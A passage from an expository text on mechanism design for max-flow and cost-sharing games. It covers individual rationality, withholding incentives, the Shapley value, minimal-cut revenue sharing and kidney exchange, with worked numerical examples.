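for every owner i, every true capacity cᵢ and every list of reports from the others. In a max-flow game, v({i}) is cᵢ if edge i joins source and sink directly, and zero otherwise. The test therefore asks for something substantial only for source-to-sink edges. Any other owner passes as long as the payoff isn't negative.

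When users share a cost, user i's charge must be at most C({i}), the cost of serving i alone. Users who might prefer to go without must also pay no more than the service is worth to them. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, trace this principle to Ransmeier's 1942 work on the Tennessee Valley Authority and show how easily ordinary formulas violate it. In their example, three towns, A, B and C, could build separate water facilities for 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million dollars a year, or a joint one for 10.6 million. A and B could also build together for 10.3 million, and B and C for 5.3 million. A and C are too far apart to save anything as a pair. The table compares the cost of going alone with three ways to divide the 10.6 million.

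| Town | Alone | By population | By water use | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 7.067 | 7.420 | 6.033 |
| B | 4.2 | 2.827 | 2.544 | 3.533 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 1.033 |

A would pay more than it would for its own supply if the cost were divided by population or by water use, even though both seem like fair criteria. A would also be subsidising its neighbours. Under the population rule, for example, B and C together pay only about 3.5 million, but adding them to a facility for A costs another 4.1 million. Regulators use the stand-alone test to look for such subsidies in utility prices, although Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, complains that people have often misunderstood and misapplied it.

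The Shapley value passes here, and the proof for the general case is short. If v is superadditive, then v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v(S) + v({i}) for every group S without i, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v({i}).

Owner i therefore adds at least v({i}) whenever it arrives, so the average of these amounts is also at least v({i}). If C is subadditive, the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that user i's average charge is at most C({i}). Every flow game is superadditive, even one built from other owners' false reports, so a truthful owner is guaranteed at least its stand-alone value ex post. A source-to-sink edge adds exactly its own capacity to any group, so its Shapley value equals its stand-alone value, as Huang and colleagues note.

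Costs are subadditive whenever a group can split up and still get the same service, because the cheapest way to serve two groups can't cost more than serving them separately. Without that option, a user can be charged more than it would cost to serve them alone. For example, if two users cost 1 each to serve alone but crowding raises the joint cost to 3, each pays 1.5 under the Shapley value.

### Truthful, but worse than staying out

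Neither DSIC nor stand-alone IR implies the other. The inverse-proportion rule from the previous section satisfies IR on the four-edge network because no edge joins source and sink directly and every payment is positive. But the rule isn't DSIC, since owner 1 gains by hiding capacity.

In the other direction, DSIC gets part of the way. If reporting zero never leaves an owner with a negative payoff, then

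φᵢ(cᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ φᵢ(0, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ 0,

so a truthful owner can't end up below zero. This doesn't establish the stand-alone test, because an owner who really leaves takes the edge along and can earn money with it.

A small network shows the gap. Edges 1 and 2 run in series from source to sink, with capacities 1 and 2, and edge 3 runs beside them directly from source to sink, with capacity 1. The maximum flow is 2, and the minimal cuts are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Suppose the organiser divides the revenue equally among the minimal cuts, then divides each cut's share in proportion to capacity. Each cut gets 1. Owner 3 has half the capacity of the first cut and a third of the second, so it gets

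1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6,

which is less than the 1 it could earn alone. Owner 1 gets 1/2 and owner 2 gets 2/3.

Yet no owner gains by under-reporting. A lower report can't increase the flow, and it reduces the owner's fraction of every cut that contains its edge. For instance, if owner 3 reports 1/2, its payoff falls to 0.4. The complete minimal-cut mechanism of Huang and colleagues avoids the problem by first giving source-to-sink owners their full capacity.

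Kidney exchanges face the same problem. Patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors, and hospitals decide which of their patient-donor pairs to enter. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) describes a mechanism for chains of transplants that start with an altruistic donor, someone who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. No hospital can improve its result by hiding pairs. But the mechanism isn't individually rational, so the hospital with the altruistic donor might stay out.

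### Holding something back

So far, owners have either joined or left. They can also do some of each, reporting part of their capacity and using the rest privately. Let w be the amount that owner i withholds and vʷ({i}) what this amount would earn on its own. Withholding never pays if

φᵢ(cᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≥ φᵢ(cᵢ − w, ĉ₋ᵢ) + vʷ({i})

for every w between 0 and cᵢ, and for every list of reports from the others. In words, the full payoff must be at least the reduced payoff plus the stand-alone value of what the owner withheld.

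This condition implies both of the earlier ones. Since vʷ({i}) is never negative, an owner can't gain from simple understatement. Setting w = cᵢ gives the stand-alone test, provided that a zero report yields at least zero. The minimal-cut division without the first payment therefore fails this condition, and it also fails for partial withholding. If owner 3 reports half its capacity and uses the other half privately, it gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 instead of 5/6.

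The converse doesn't hold. Suppose a rule pays the owner of a source-to-sink edge 0.7 for half a unit of capacity and 1 for a whole unit. The payment rises with capacity and is never below the stand-alone value. But an owner with a whole unit can report half, collect 0.7 and earn another 0.5 privately, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1.

A rule can have this flaw even without a bonus for small contributions. *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) gives an example with two traders. The first trader owns none of the good and values every unit at 2. The second owns two units and values one unit at 1 and an additional unit at 1/2, so its stand-alone value is 3/2. The rule gives each unit to whoever values it most and pays the second trader exactly the stand-alone value of what it reveals. If the second trader reveals both units, it gets 3/2. If it hides one, it gets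 1 for the other and consumes the hidden unit, which is also worth 1, for a total of 2. It gains by withholding because each unit is now valued as a first unit. Paying exactly the stand-alone value gives no such advantage on a source-to-sink edge, where every unit of capacity earns the same.

*Mix and Match* (2010) explains that a hospital in a kidney exchange may be able to get kidneys for more of its patients by leaving some pairs out of the exchange and matching them internally. Suppose seven pairs are in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Hospital A has pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and hospital B has pairs 1, 5 and 6. At most three swaps are possible, and they leave out pair 1, 3, 5 or 7.

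- If the exchange would leave out pair 3 or 7, A can hide pairs 2 and 3 and swap them internally. To make as many swaps as possible among the rest, the exchange has to match 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. All four of A's patients now get kidneys, instead of three.
- If the exchange would leave out pair 1 or 5, B can hide pairs 5 and 6. The exchange then matches 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and all three of B's patients get kidneys, instead of two.

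An exchange that always makes as many swaps as possible therefore gives one of the hospitals a reason to hide pairs. Neither hospital would do better by leaving altogether, though, because each could serve only two patients alone.

Preventing such behaviour can greatly reduce the number of transplants. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) reports Ashlagi and Roth's proof that, even if only two-way swaps are allowed, no strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism can guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants. A randomised mechanism achieves at least half, and no randomised mechanism can guarantee more than seven-eighths. Individual rationality can reduce the number of transplants even without strategyproofness. In an example from *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (2016), only one matching serves at least as many of each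 hospital's patients as the hospital could serve alone, and it is half the size of the largest matching.

### Why traders withhold

An owner with no private use for the hidden capacity can also profit from withholding it, if scarcity raises the price. Zhang and Huang (2019), in *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information*, consider a link provider with one user, where the price equals the user's value for the last unit sold. For illustration, suppose the user values the x-th unit at 10 − x and each unit costs the provider 2. If the provider truthfully reports ample capacity, it sells 8 units at a price of 2 and makes no profit. If it claims a capacity of only 4, the price rises to 6 and it makes 4 × (6 − 2) = 16. The total gain to provider and user falls from 32 to 24. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, mentions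 the destruction of crops and false reports of oil reserves as well-known examples.

Another of Lahiri's examples compares destroying goods with hiding them. With one choice of numbers, two traders each value their first two units at 5 and any further units at 1. One owns six units and the other none. The market price is 1, and the owner's total gain is 14, no more than it would get by keeping everything. If it destroys three units, the price rises to 5 and its gain rises to 15. If it instead hides three and consumes them after trading, it gains between 18 and 22, depending on how many of the other three it sells.

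These examples concern particular prices, but the classic results cover whole classes of mechanisms for exchange economies, in which people own bundles of goods and a mechanism redistributes them. Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1979 that every individually rational and Pareto-optimal mechanism can be manipulated by withholding goods. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Postlewaite assumed that agents consume everything they withhold, and William Thomson extended the result in 1987 to agents who recover only part of it. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, then showed that both results hold for Pareto-optimal mechanisms even without individual rationality. For example, if a mechanism gives everything to one trader, all the others would want to hide what they own.

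Wei, in *Manipulation and implementation of resource allocation mechanisms*, also considers agents who lie about their preferences. If demand for goods is normal, truth-telling can be a Nash equilibrium of a Pareto-optimal and individually rational mechanism only if the initial ownership is already Pareto-optimal, so that no mutually beneficial trades remain.

In a max-flow game, the Shapley value removes the incentive to withhold on every network. The organiser is free to choose such payments because owners care only about money and the maximum flow is efficient however they divide the revenue. Postlewaite's argument, by contrast, uses preferences that aren't quasi-linear, so money can't move satisfaction from one person to another at a constant rate. The mechanism must also produce a Pareto-optimal allocation of whatever the agents reveal, which restricts who consumes what and hence how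 well off each agent can be. But quasi-linear preferences aren't enough to prevent withholding, since both of Lahiri's examples have them.

### When the outside option varies

According to Martimort and Stole, textbooks usually treat an agent's outside option as a fixed amount that doesn't depend on private information. The organiser then needs to check IR only at the smallest capacity, provided a truthful owner's payoff never falls as its capacity rises. But v({i}) rises with the capacity of a source-to-sink edge, so the organiser has to check every capacity. In the three-edge network, if owner 3's true capacity is x, dividing the revenue among the minimal cuts leaves its total payment x/(2(2 + x)) below its stand-alone value. This shortfall rises from 0.1 for a capacity of 1/2 to 0.17 for a capacity of 1 and 0.25 for a capacity of 2, so the owner has more reason to leave when its capacity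 is larger.

Outside options are easier to handle when they are public. *Mechanism design for resource allocation with applications to centralized multi-commodity routing* (2015) studies agents who can't over-report and whose outside payoffs depend only on public information. The organiser can then maximise the smallest gain any agent makes over its outside payoff, and the mechanism can remain strategy-proof because no report can change the outside payoffs. If outside options are private, a promise to match them may give agents a new reason to lie. Suppose George's Shapley charge is 4,000 and the organiser promises that nobody will pay more than their best alternative. George could lower his charge to 3,000 by falsely claiming that a neighbour would sell him water for that price.

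Private outside options can change the outcome as well as the payments. Figueroa and Skreta (2006), in *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design*, found that these options can determine which assignment of objects earns a seller the most. In a later version, Figueroa and Skreta (2007) added that the options can affect the efficiency of a revenue-maximising auction.

In the 2006 paper, buyers may also care who gets the objects even if they stay out of the auction. Stand-alone values don't include such effects. Suppose customers in the three-edge network will pay for at most 1.5 units of oil. After leaving, owner 3 earns 1 if customers buy from it first, but only 0.5 if they buy from owners 1 and 2 first. The amount the organiser must offer owner 3 therefore depends on what everyone expects to happen if it leaves.

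An agent who leaves may also make a private deal with someone who stays. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, gives an example with three traders and two goods. The first two traders own 100 units of each good and the third owns 140 of each. In a competitive market, the first two each end up with 60 units of one good and 140 of the other, so together they have 120 and 280. If the second trader stays away, prices change and the first ends up with 57.5 and 185. Together with the 100 units of each good that the second trader kept, the pair has 157.5 and 285. This is more of both goods, so they can divide the total in a way that makes both better off.

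Some rules prevent this when there is only one good and preferences are single-peaked, as with the uniform rule. *Variable population manipulations of reallocation rules in economies with single-peaked preferences* (2022) proves it for a family of efficient rules that leave everyone at least as well off as with their original endowment.

Faynzilberg (1997), in *Participation Rights and Mechanism Design*, raises a more basic objection to the usual definition of IR by separating the right to stay out from the right to be let in. Voluntary participation requires only the right to stay out, but a rule that must offer every possible agent an acceptable deal also grants the right to be let in. An organiser without that obligation may do better by leaving some agents out. In the three-edge network with unlimited demand, excluding owner 3 would leave the total at 2, because owner 3 would earn 1 alone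 and owners 1 and 2 would earn 1 together. Excluding an owner whose edge the others need would lower the total.

### Joining one at a time

The stand-alone test uses only the average Shapley payoff, so it doesn't show whether agents would be willing to join one by one and be paid what they add on arrival. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, asks what would happen if agents could wait. At each step, an agent who hasn't yet joined is chosen at random. That agent can join at once and collect its marginal contribution, or let another outsider go first and try again later. Everyone has to join eventually.

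If two unit edges run in series, the first owner to join adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, more than the zero they would earn alone, but neither wants to join first. Lim proved that the same problem arises in every convex game except those in which each agent always adds the same amount, even though the Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core. In submodular games, marginal contributions never rise as the group grows, so nobody gains by waiting.

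A mechanism can make owners willing to join without delay and still violate individual rationality. In the earlier example of two private unit edges that lead to one public unit edge, the first owner to join gets 1 and the second gets nothing, so neither wants to wait. But each gets only 1/2 on average, half of what it could earn alone, and would leave if Lim's model allowed it.

Waiting is also a problem when users share costs. If Alice joins the water-pipe project first, she pays 8,000, but if she joins second, she pays 2,000. The organiser can fix this with refunds. When George joins after Alice, he pays 4,000, of which 1,000 covers the extra cost and 3,000 goes back to Alice. If George joins first, he pays 7,000. Alice later pays 5,000, of which 2,000 covers her stretch of pipe and 3,000 goes to George. In either order, Alice ends up paying 5,000 and George 4,000, so neither gains by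 waiting. Lim proved that payments like these can support any budget-balanced division, as long as the organiser can pay agents and collect money from them along the way.

Simpler payment rules may change the final division. Lim also considers a rule that gives the players who have already joined equal shares of whatever the newcomer doesn't receive, while staying as close as possible to the original Shapley payments. When two unit edges feed a single unit edge, this rule reduces the payoff of the single edge's owner from 2/3 to 7/12 and raises the payoffs of the other two owners from 1/6 to 5/24 each. In another of Lim's examples, two players create all the value and a third adds nothing. The rule still pays the third player, so the other two receive less than they could earn together without the third.

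## Owners with private capacities

Research on max-flow games usually takes the capacities as given (Kalai and Zemel, 1982; Xiao et al., 2026; Lu et al., 2026). Huang et al. instead let each owner report its capacity, and looked for ways to divide the revenue that make truthful reporting each owner's best choice.

In their model, the network has no cycles, and each edge has a different owner and lies on at least one path from source to sink. The network's layout is public, but only owner i knows its edge's capacity cᵢ, and it can report any ĉᵢ from zero up to cᵢ. The organiser computes the maximum flow at the reported capacities, picks paths to carry it, and divides all the revenue among the owners. Carrying flow costs nothing, so owners care only about how much money they get, not which paths the organiser picks. By the test for owners who can only understate, a rule is therefore DSIC exactly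 when no owner's payment falls as its own report rises.

### The core rewards hidden capacity

Huang and colleagues proved that no truthful rule always picks a core division, which is one that gives no group a reason to leave. The four-edge network is enough to show this.

Suppose edge 1 has capacity 2 and the other edges have capacity 1. The revenue is 2. Owners 1, 3 and 4 can earn all of it without owner 2, so owner 2 gets nothing in the core. Owner 2 can earn 1 with either owner 3 or owner 4, so owners 3 and 4 must each get at least 1. Their shares use up the revenue, so the only core division is (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives nothing to owner 1, who has the largest edge.

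Now suppose all four owners report a capacity of 1. The organiser still has 2 to divide, so at least one owner gets a positive payment. The owners' positions are symmetrical, so we can relabel the edges so that this is owner 1. Suppose its true capacity is 2. It gets nothing if it reports truthfully and a positive amount if it reports 1. The other three owners are truthful in this example, so truthful reporting isn't even a Nash equilibrium.

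Picking a core division by lottery doesn't help. If each possible division gives every group S at least v(S), the expected payments do too, so they also form a core division and the same argument applies to them.

Huang and colleagues compare the example to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. In the example, extra capacity leaves the total flow unchanged and hurts its owner. Braess's paradox can't happen on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining pieces end to end or side by side. The four-edge network is series-parallel, so the problem with the core occurs even on networks where Braess's paradox can't.

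Game theorists had already found a similar conflict without any private information. A rule is coalitionally monotonic if no member of a group gets less when that group's value rises and no other value changes. Young proved in 1985 that no core rule has this property for games with five or more players, and Housman and Clark (1998) extended the result to four. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove it with a family of games that includes the four-edge network. Raising the capacity of edge 3 from 1 to 2 changes only the value of {1, 2, 3}, which rises from 1 to 2, and the core shrinks to (1, 1, 0, 0). Owner 3 now gets nothing, so a coalitionally monotonic core rule must also have paid owner 3 nothing when all capacities were 1. The same argument applies to each of the other three owners, so the rule would have paid all four nothing,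 which is impossible because they had 2 to share.

Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who wrote that someone who cares about monotonicity because it "provides incentives" should sometimes discard the core. They also show that the conflict remains with the bargaining set, a set of divisions that contains the core. The bargaining set allows a division that one player objects to, as long as the player the objection is against can make a valid counterobjection. When one edge of the four-edge network has capacity 2, the bargaining set is the same as the core, so the owner of that edge still gets nothing if they report its capacity truthfully.

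The conflict can arise only with four or more players. For three players, Housman and Clark found infinitely many core rules that are coalitionally monotonic. Any of these would be truthful on a network of three edges, because a higher capacity raises the value only of groups that include its owner. A truthful core rule also exists where edges 1 and 2 both feed edge 3. Since nobody can earn anything without edge 3, the organiser can pay owner 3 the whole revenue, and owners 1 and 2 receive nothing whatever they report.

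### Paying the Shapley value

The Shapley value removes the incentive to hide capacity. Owner i's payment is a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

over the groups S that do not contain i, where the organiser computes both values from the reports. The second term doesn't depend on owner i's report at all. The first can't fall when owner i reports more, because any flow that fits through a smaller edge also fits through a larger one. So the payment never falls as the report rises, and the mechanism is DSIC.

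It also passes the stand-alone test, by the superadditivity argument of the previous section.

With capacities (2, 1, 1, 1), we can find the Shapley value by starting from the case where every capacity is 1 and every owner gets 1/2. Raising the capacity of edge 1 to 2 changes only the value of {1, 3, 4}, which rises from 1 to 2. Each member of this group now adds one unit more when it arrives third, just after the other two. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so the payments of owners 1, 3 and 4 each rise by 1/12. Owner 2 used to add a unit when it arrived last, in 6 of the 24 orders. It now adds nothing then, because the other three can already earn 2, so its payment falls by 1/4. The result is

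(7/12, 1/4, 7/12, 7/12).

If owner 1 hides its second unit, the organiser sees four unit edges and pays it 1/2, so owner 1 loses 1/12 by lying. However, the division that gives this incentive to be truthful lies outside the core, because owners 1, 3 and 4 get 7/4 between them and could earn 2 on their own.

### Strong monotonicity

Truthfulness here follows from a more general property that Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, called strong monotonicity. If a player's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another with the same players, the player must get at least as much in the first game as in the other. Reporting more capacity raises an owner's marginal contribution to some groups and lowers it to none, so any budget-balanced rule with this property is DSIC for capacities.

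Young (1985) proved that the Shapley value is the only strongly monotonic rule that is also budget-balanced and symmetric, where symmetry means that relabelling the players relabels their payments accordingly. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes this theorem as a characterisation that emphasises individual incentives, and notes that strong monotonicity implies coalitional monotonicity. The Shapley value is therefore coalitionally monotonic, which is another way to see that it must lie outside the core in some four-player games.

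These modest requirements leave only one rule, and a proof in Pintér (2008), *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, makes the reason fairly clear. The proof compares a game with a more symmetrical one in which some player makes the same contributions. Strong monotonicity, applied in both directions, then requires that player's payment to be the same in both games.

We can try this on two unit edges, 1 and 2, that feed a single unit edge 3. Owner 3 adds nothing if it arrives first and adds 1 if anyone else is already there. In a second game, any player alone earns nothing, any pair earns 1, and all three together earn 2. The three players are interchangeable, so each gets 2/3. Owner 3 makes the same contributions in both games, so it must also get 2/3 on the network. Owners 1 and 2 are interchangeable on the network, so they split the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each. These are the Shapley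 values, found without using the Shapley formula. Larger games need longer chains of comparisons.

However, Young's theorem doesn't make the Shapley value the only truthful way to share revenue on a network. Strong monotonicity restricts how shares can differ between any two games, while DSIC compares only games that differ in one owner's report. Young's theorem also covers all superadditive games, and Pintér warns that requirements that single out one rule on one class of games may not do so on a smaller class, so someone would have to check the max-flow games separately. Finally, an organiser can see the layout of the network, which contains information that the values of the groups don't, and the minimal-cut mechanism below uses that information.

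### Networks where truth and the core agree

On some networks, the Shapley value is in the core whatever the owners report, and the organiser can have both properties at once. Xiao and colleagues' results on convex games help to identify them. Call an edge private if only one source-to-sink path uses it, and shared otherwise. Their condition for convexity, that all paths can run full at once, is equivalent to two simpler ones:

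- Every path contains a private edge, and the network has no loops.
- Every shared edge has enough capacity for all the paths through it to run full at the same time.

The four-edge network fails the first condition because each edge lies on two of the four paths, so no edge is private. No choice of capacities can therefore make the game convex.

If the network consists of entirely separate routes, by contrast, every edge is private and the game is convex at any capacities, so the Shapley mechanism's allocation is always in the core. It is also easy to calculate, because the organiser divides the capacity of each route equally among the owners along it. If a route has two edges with capacities 1 and 2, it can carry 1 unit and each owner gets 1/2. The impossibility result for the core therefore applies to networks in general, and doesn't rule out a truthful core rule for some particular networks.

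When edges are shared, whether the Shapley value is in the core depends on the reported capacities. Suppose edges 1 and 2 have capacity 1 and feed an edge 3 of capacity 2. Both conditions hold, and the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2, 1), which is in the core. If owner 3 reports a capacity of only 1, the second condition fails and the payments become (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), which are not in the core of the reported game. Owner 3 has no reason to make this report, because it lowers its payment from 1 to 2/3. But an organiser still can't use the Shapley value here to guarantee a core division for every possible report.

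### Using the hidden capacity privately

Owner i never gains by withholding w units of capacity if the payment for reporting full capacity is at least the payment for reporting the reduced capacity plus vʷ({i}), the amount the withheld units could earn alone.

The Shapley value meets this condition because the maximum flow is superadditive in capacities. Write F(c) for the maximum flow when the capacities are c. Then

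F(c + c′) ≥ F(c) + F(c′).

To see this, take a maximum flow for c and another for c′ and add them edge by edge. The sum still balances at every node, and no edge carries more than its combined capacity.

Now take any group S without owner i. Let v be the values when owner i reports everything, and v⁻ the values when it withholds w. We can split the capacities of S ∪ {i} into what the organiser sees after the withholding and the w units that owner i keeps. Superadditivity gives

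v(S ∪ {i}) ≥ v⁻(S ∪ {i}) + vʷ({i}).

The value v(S) is the same whether or not owner i withholds capacity, because owner i's edge isn't in S. Subtracting v(S) from both sides shows that owner i's contribution to S with its full capacity is at least its contribution after withholding plus what the withheld units earn privately. This holds for every S, so it also holds for owner i's average contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley value.

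This guarantee adds little for owners with a single edge, because capacity on a source-to-sink edge earns the same inside the mechanism as outside, and capacity on any other edge is useless by itself. It matters more when an owner has several edges and could run a private route. Suppose one firm owns edges 1 and 3 of the four-edge network, with capacities 2 and 1, and two other owners hold edges 2 and 4, each with capacity 1. The firm's Shapley value is 7/6. If it withheld one unit on each of its edges, it would earn 1 from its private route, but its payment from the organiser would fall to 1/6, so its total would still be 7/6. If it left the mechanism altogether, it would earn only 1.

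### The minimal-cut mechanism

Huang and colleagues designed another truthful mechanism, based on minimal cuts. After the owners have reported, it works as follows:

1. Pay every owner of a source-to-sink edge its reported capacity, then remove these edges from the network.
2. Find the maximum flow F of what remains, and list all its minimal cuts.
3. Divide F equally among the minimal cuts.
4. Divide each cut's part among the owners of its edges, in proportion to their reported capacities.

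If m is the number of minimal cuts and ĉ(M) is the total reported capacity of cut M, an owner i in the remaining network gets

(F/m) × Σ ĉᵢ/ĉ(M),

where the sum runs over the minimal cuts M that contain edge i. The payments use up the revenue exactly, because the fractions within each cut add up to 1.

The four-edge network has no source-to-sink edges, so the first step does nothing. The minimal cuts are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. With capacities (2, 1, 1, 1), the flow is 2 and each cut gets 1. Owner 1 has two of the three units of capacity in the first cut, so it gets 2/3 and owner 2 gets 1/3. Owners 3 and 4 split the other cut's part equally. The payments are

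(2/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2).

If owner 1 reports 1, every capacity looks the same and it gets 1/2.

The mechanism is DSIC because a higher report never lowers an owner's payment. A source-to-sink owner is paid the capacity it reports, so a higher report increases its payment. For any other owner, a higher report raises the flow F or leaves it unchanged. It does not affect the number of cuts m or which cuts contain edge i, since these depend only on the layout. It raises the owner's fraction of each cut containing edge i, because ĉᵢ is the numerator but only part of the denominator.

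Individual rationality is even easier to prove. The first step pays source-to-sink owners their stand-alone value, and no other owner can earn anything alone. Without this step, the mechanism could pay a source-to-sink owner too little, as in the earlier example where an owner got 5/6 instead of 1. The step also ensures that owners gain nothing by withholding capacity for private use. Each unit a source-to-sink owner withholds reduces its payment by one unit and earns it one unit outside the mechanism, and no other owner has a private use for its capacity.

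### Why minimal cuts work and minimum cuts fail

An organiser might prefer to pay only the edges that limit the flow, which the same mechanism would do if it used minimum cuts instead of minimal ones. If there is only one minimum cut, the mechanism pays each edge in the cut its capacity, which is the familiar core division. If there are several, it pays the average of these divisions. The result is in the core in both cases, so the rule can't be truthful.

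This happens because owners can affect which cuts are minimum. At capacities (2, 1, 1, 1), only {3, 4} is a minimum cut, so owner 1 gets nothing. If owner 1 reports 1 instead, the two cuts have equal capacity, and if it reports slightly less than 1, {1, 2} becomes the only minimum cut. The table shows owner 1's payment for different reports when its true capacity is 2 and the others truthfully report 1.

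| Owner 1 reports | Average over minimum cuts | Shapley value | Minimal-cut mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 (the truth) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Under the average over minimum cuts, owner 1 does best by reporting just under 1, and this false report also reduces revenue. For example, a report of 0.9 lowers the flow the organiser can plan for from 2 to 1.9. Under the other two rules, owner 1's payment rises with its report up to its true capacity.

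The two truthful rules agree up to a report of 1 but differ above it. Owner 1's second unit can matter only to a group that contains edges 3 and 4 but lacks edge 2, so it has a small effect on the Shapley value. The minimal-cut mechanism pays more for that unit because it depends only on owner 1's fraction of the capacity in the cut. The difference is clearer if edge 1's true capacity is 3. No group can use the third unit, so every group's value is unchanged and the Shapley value stays at 7/12, while the minimal-cut mechanism pays owner 1 three quarters of its cut's part, or 3/4. Two networks can therefore have the same value for every group but lead to different payments under the minimal-cut mechanism, which can't happen with a rule that depends only on the game.

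Whether an organiser should prefer the Shapley value or minimal cuts depends partly on what the payments are meant to measure. The Shapley value pays owners for their contributions to possible groups, while minimal cuts pay them for their fraction of each set of edges that the flow has to cross. Both still depend on tests of capacity, since an owner with capacity 1 who could report 2 undetected would raise its payment from 1/2 to 7/12 under the Shapley value and to 2/3 under minimal cuts.

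### Too many cuts

The minimal-cut mechanism is easy to apply to four edges but can become impractical on larger networks. Suppose 30 separate routes run from source to sink, each with two edges in series. A minimal cut contains exactly one edge from each route, so there are 2³⁰ minimal cuts, more than a billion for only 60 owners. A computer that processed a million cuts a second would take about 18 minutes with 30 routes and more than 36,000 years with 60.

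The main difficulty is the number of cuts, since each one can be found quickly. *A Generalized Framework for Listing Cuts and Graphs* describes a method by Provan and Shier that lists the minimal source-to-sink cuts of a directed network, taking time at most proportional to the number of edges for each cut. Huang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could find the payments without listing the cuts. This is sometimes possible. If every edge in the example has capacity 1, each cut has the same total capacity and each edge belongs to half of the cuts, so every owner gets 1/2.

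The Shapley value also takes too long to compute when there are many owners. On separate routes the simple formula above avoids this problem, and Xiao and colleagues' algorithm can check whether a network without loops is convex in time proportional to its size. But many networks aren't convex. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* (van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers, 2022) considers a related class of games based on whether the members of a group are connected. Computing the Shapley value of these games is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The paper's algorithm is still fast if the network has low treewidth, which roughly means that it resembles a tree. The hardness result is for connectivity games, so it doesn't settle how hard the Shapley value is to compute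 for flow games.

Core rules differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that one well-known core division, the nucleolus, is NP-hard to compute in flow games with general capacities. The nucleolus makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible, then the next worst, and so on. Paying the owners of a single minimum cut is much easier, because one maximum-flow calculation finds such a cut, but this rule is one of those that reward owners for hiding capacity.

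Sampling, which Kroupa and Votroubek suggest for the Shapley value, can make both truthful mechanisms easier to compute, and it need not weaken the incentives. For the Shapley value, the organiser can draw some orders at random before anyone reports and pay each owner its average contribution in those orders. In any single order, an owner's contribution never falls as its report rises and is never below its stand-alone value, and the owners' contributions add up to the revenue. The average over any fixed sample has the same properties, so the mechanism remains exactly DSIC, individually rational and budget-balanced, even if the sample is too small to approximate the true Shapley values well.

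The organiser can treat minimal cuts in the same way, because they depend only on the layout and can be drawn in advance. Minimum cuts can't be drawn in advance, because nobody knows which cuts are minimum until the owners report their capacities. After paying the source-to-sink owners, the organiser divides the remaining flow value only among the sampled cuts. If the routes are separate, the organiser can draw a minimal cut by choosing one edge from each route at random. In more complicated networks, it may be hard to draw every cut with equal probability. An owner whose edge appears in none of the sampled cuts gets nothing.

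### Owners with several edges

Both proofs assume that each owner has one edge, and Huang and colleagues suggest studying ownership of several edges in future research. The Shapley value also works when a firm owns several edges. Reporting more capacity on any of them never lowers the value of a group that includes the firm, so the mechanism stays truthful, and superadditivity still guarantees the firm at least its stand-alone value.

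The minimal-cut mechanism adapts less well. A firm still has no reason to understate, since a higher report on any of its edges raises its fraction of the cuts they belong to and never lowers the flow. But the first step protects only edges that join source and sink directly, and a firm with a whole route of its own can also earn money alone. Suppose a firm owns both edges of one route, each with capacity 1. A second route belongs to two other owners and has edges of capacity 1 and 10. The flow is 2, and each of the four minimal cuts gets 1/2. The firm gets half of this from each of the two cuts that include the smaller edge of the other route, and only one eleventh of it from each of the two that include the larger edge. Its total is

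1/4 + 1/4 + 1/22 + 1/22 = 13/22,

or about 0.59, although it could earn 1 by leaving. The organiser could pay such firms their stand-alone value first, as it does with source-to-sink edges, but this would need a new proof if other owners also use parts of the route. The number of sources and sinks is less of a problem, since Huang and colleagues say that their main results extend to networks with several of each.

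### Paying for idle edges

Both truthful mechanisms can pay owners whose edges carry no flow. When the capacities are (2, 1, 1, 1), the organiser can send the whole flow over edge 1 and leave edge 2 empty. Owner 2 still gets 1/4 under the Shapley value and 1/3 under the minimal-cut mechanism.

An idle owner may even get more than a busy one. Suppose edges 1 and 2 have capacities 2 and 3, edges 3 and 4 still have capacity 1, and the organiser again sends two units over edge 1. Under the minimal-cut mechanism, owner 1 gets 2/5 for carrying both units to the middle node, while owner 2, whose edge carries nothing, gets 3/5, more than any other owner.

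This is less strange when carrying flow is free. The organiser could just as well have sent the flow over edge 2, and it would be odd for payments to depend on a choice between two equally good routes. Edge 2 also gives the network a spare connection if edge 1 fails. But Huang and colleagues accept that such payments would be unreasonable if carrying flow were costly. Owner 1 might spend more on carrying two units than the 2/5 it receives, and would then prefer to report no capacity. The organiser's choice of edges would also matter, and it would need to ask the owners about their costs as well as their capacities.

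## Owners with private costs

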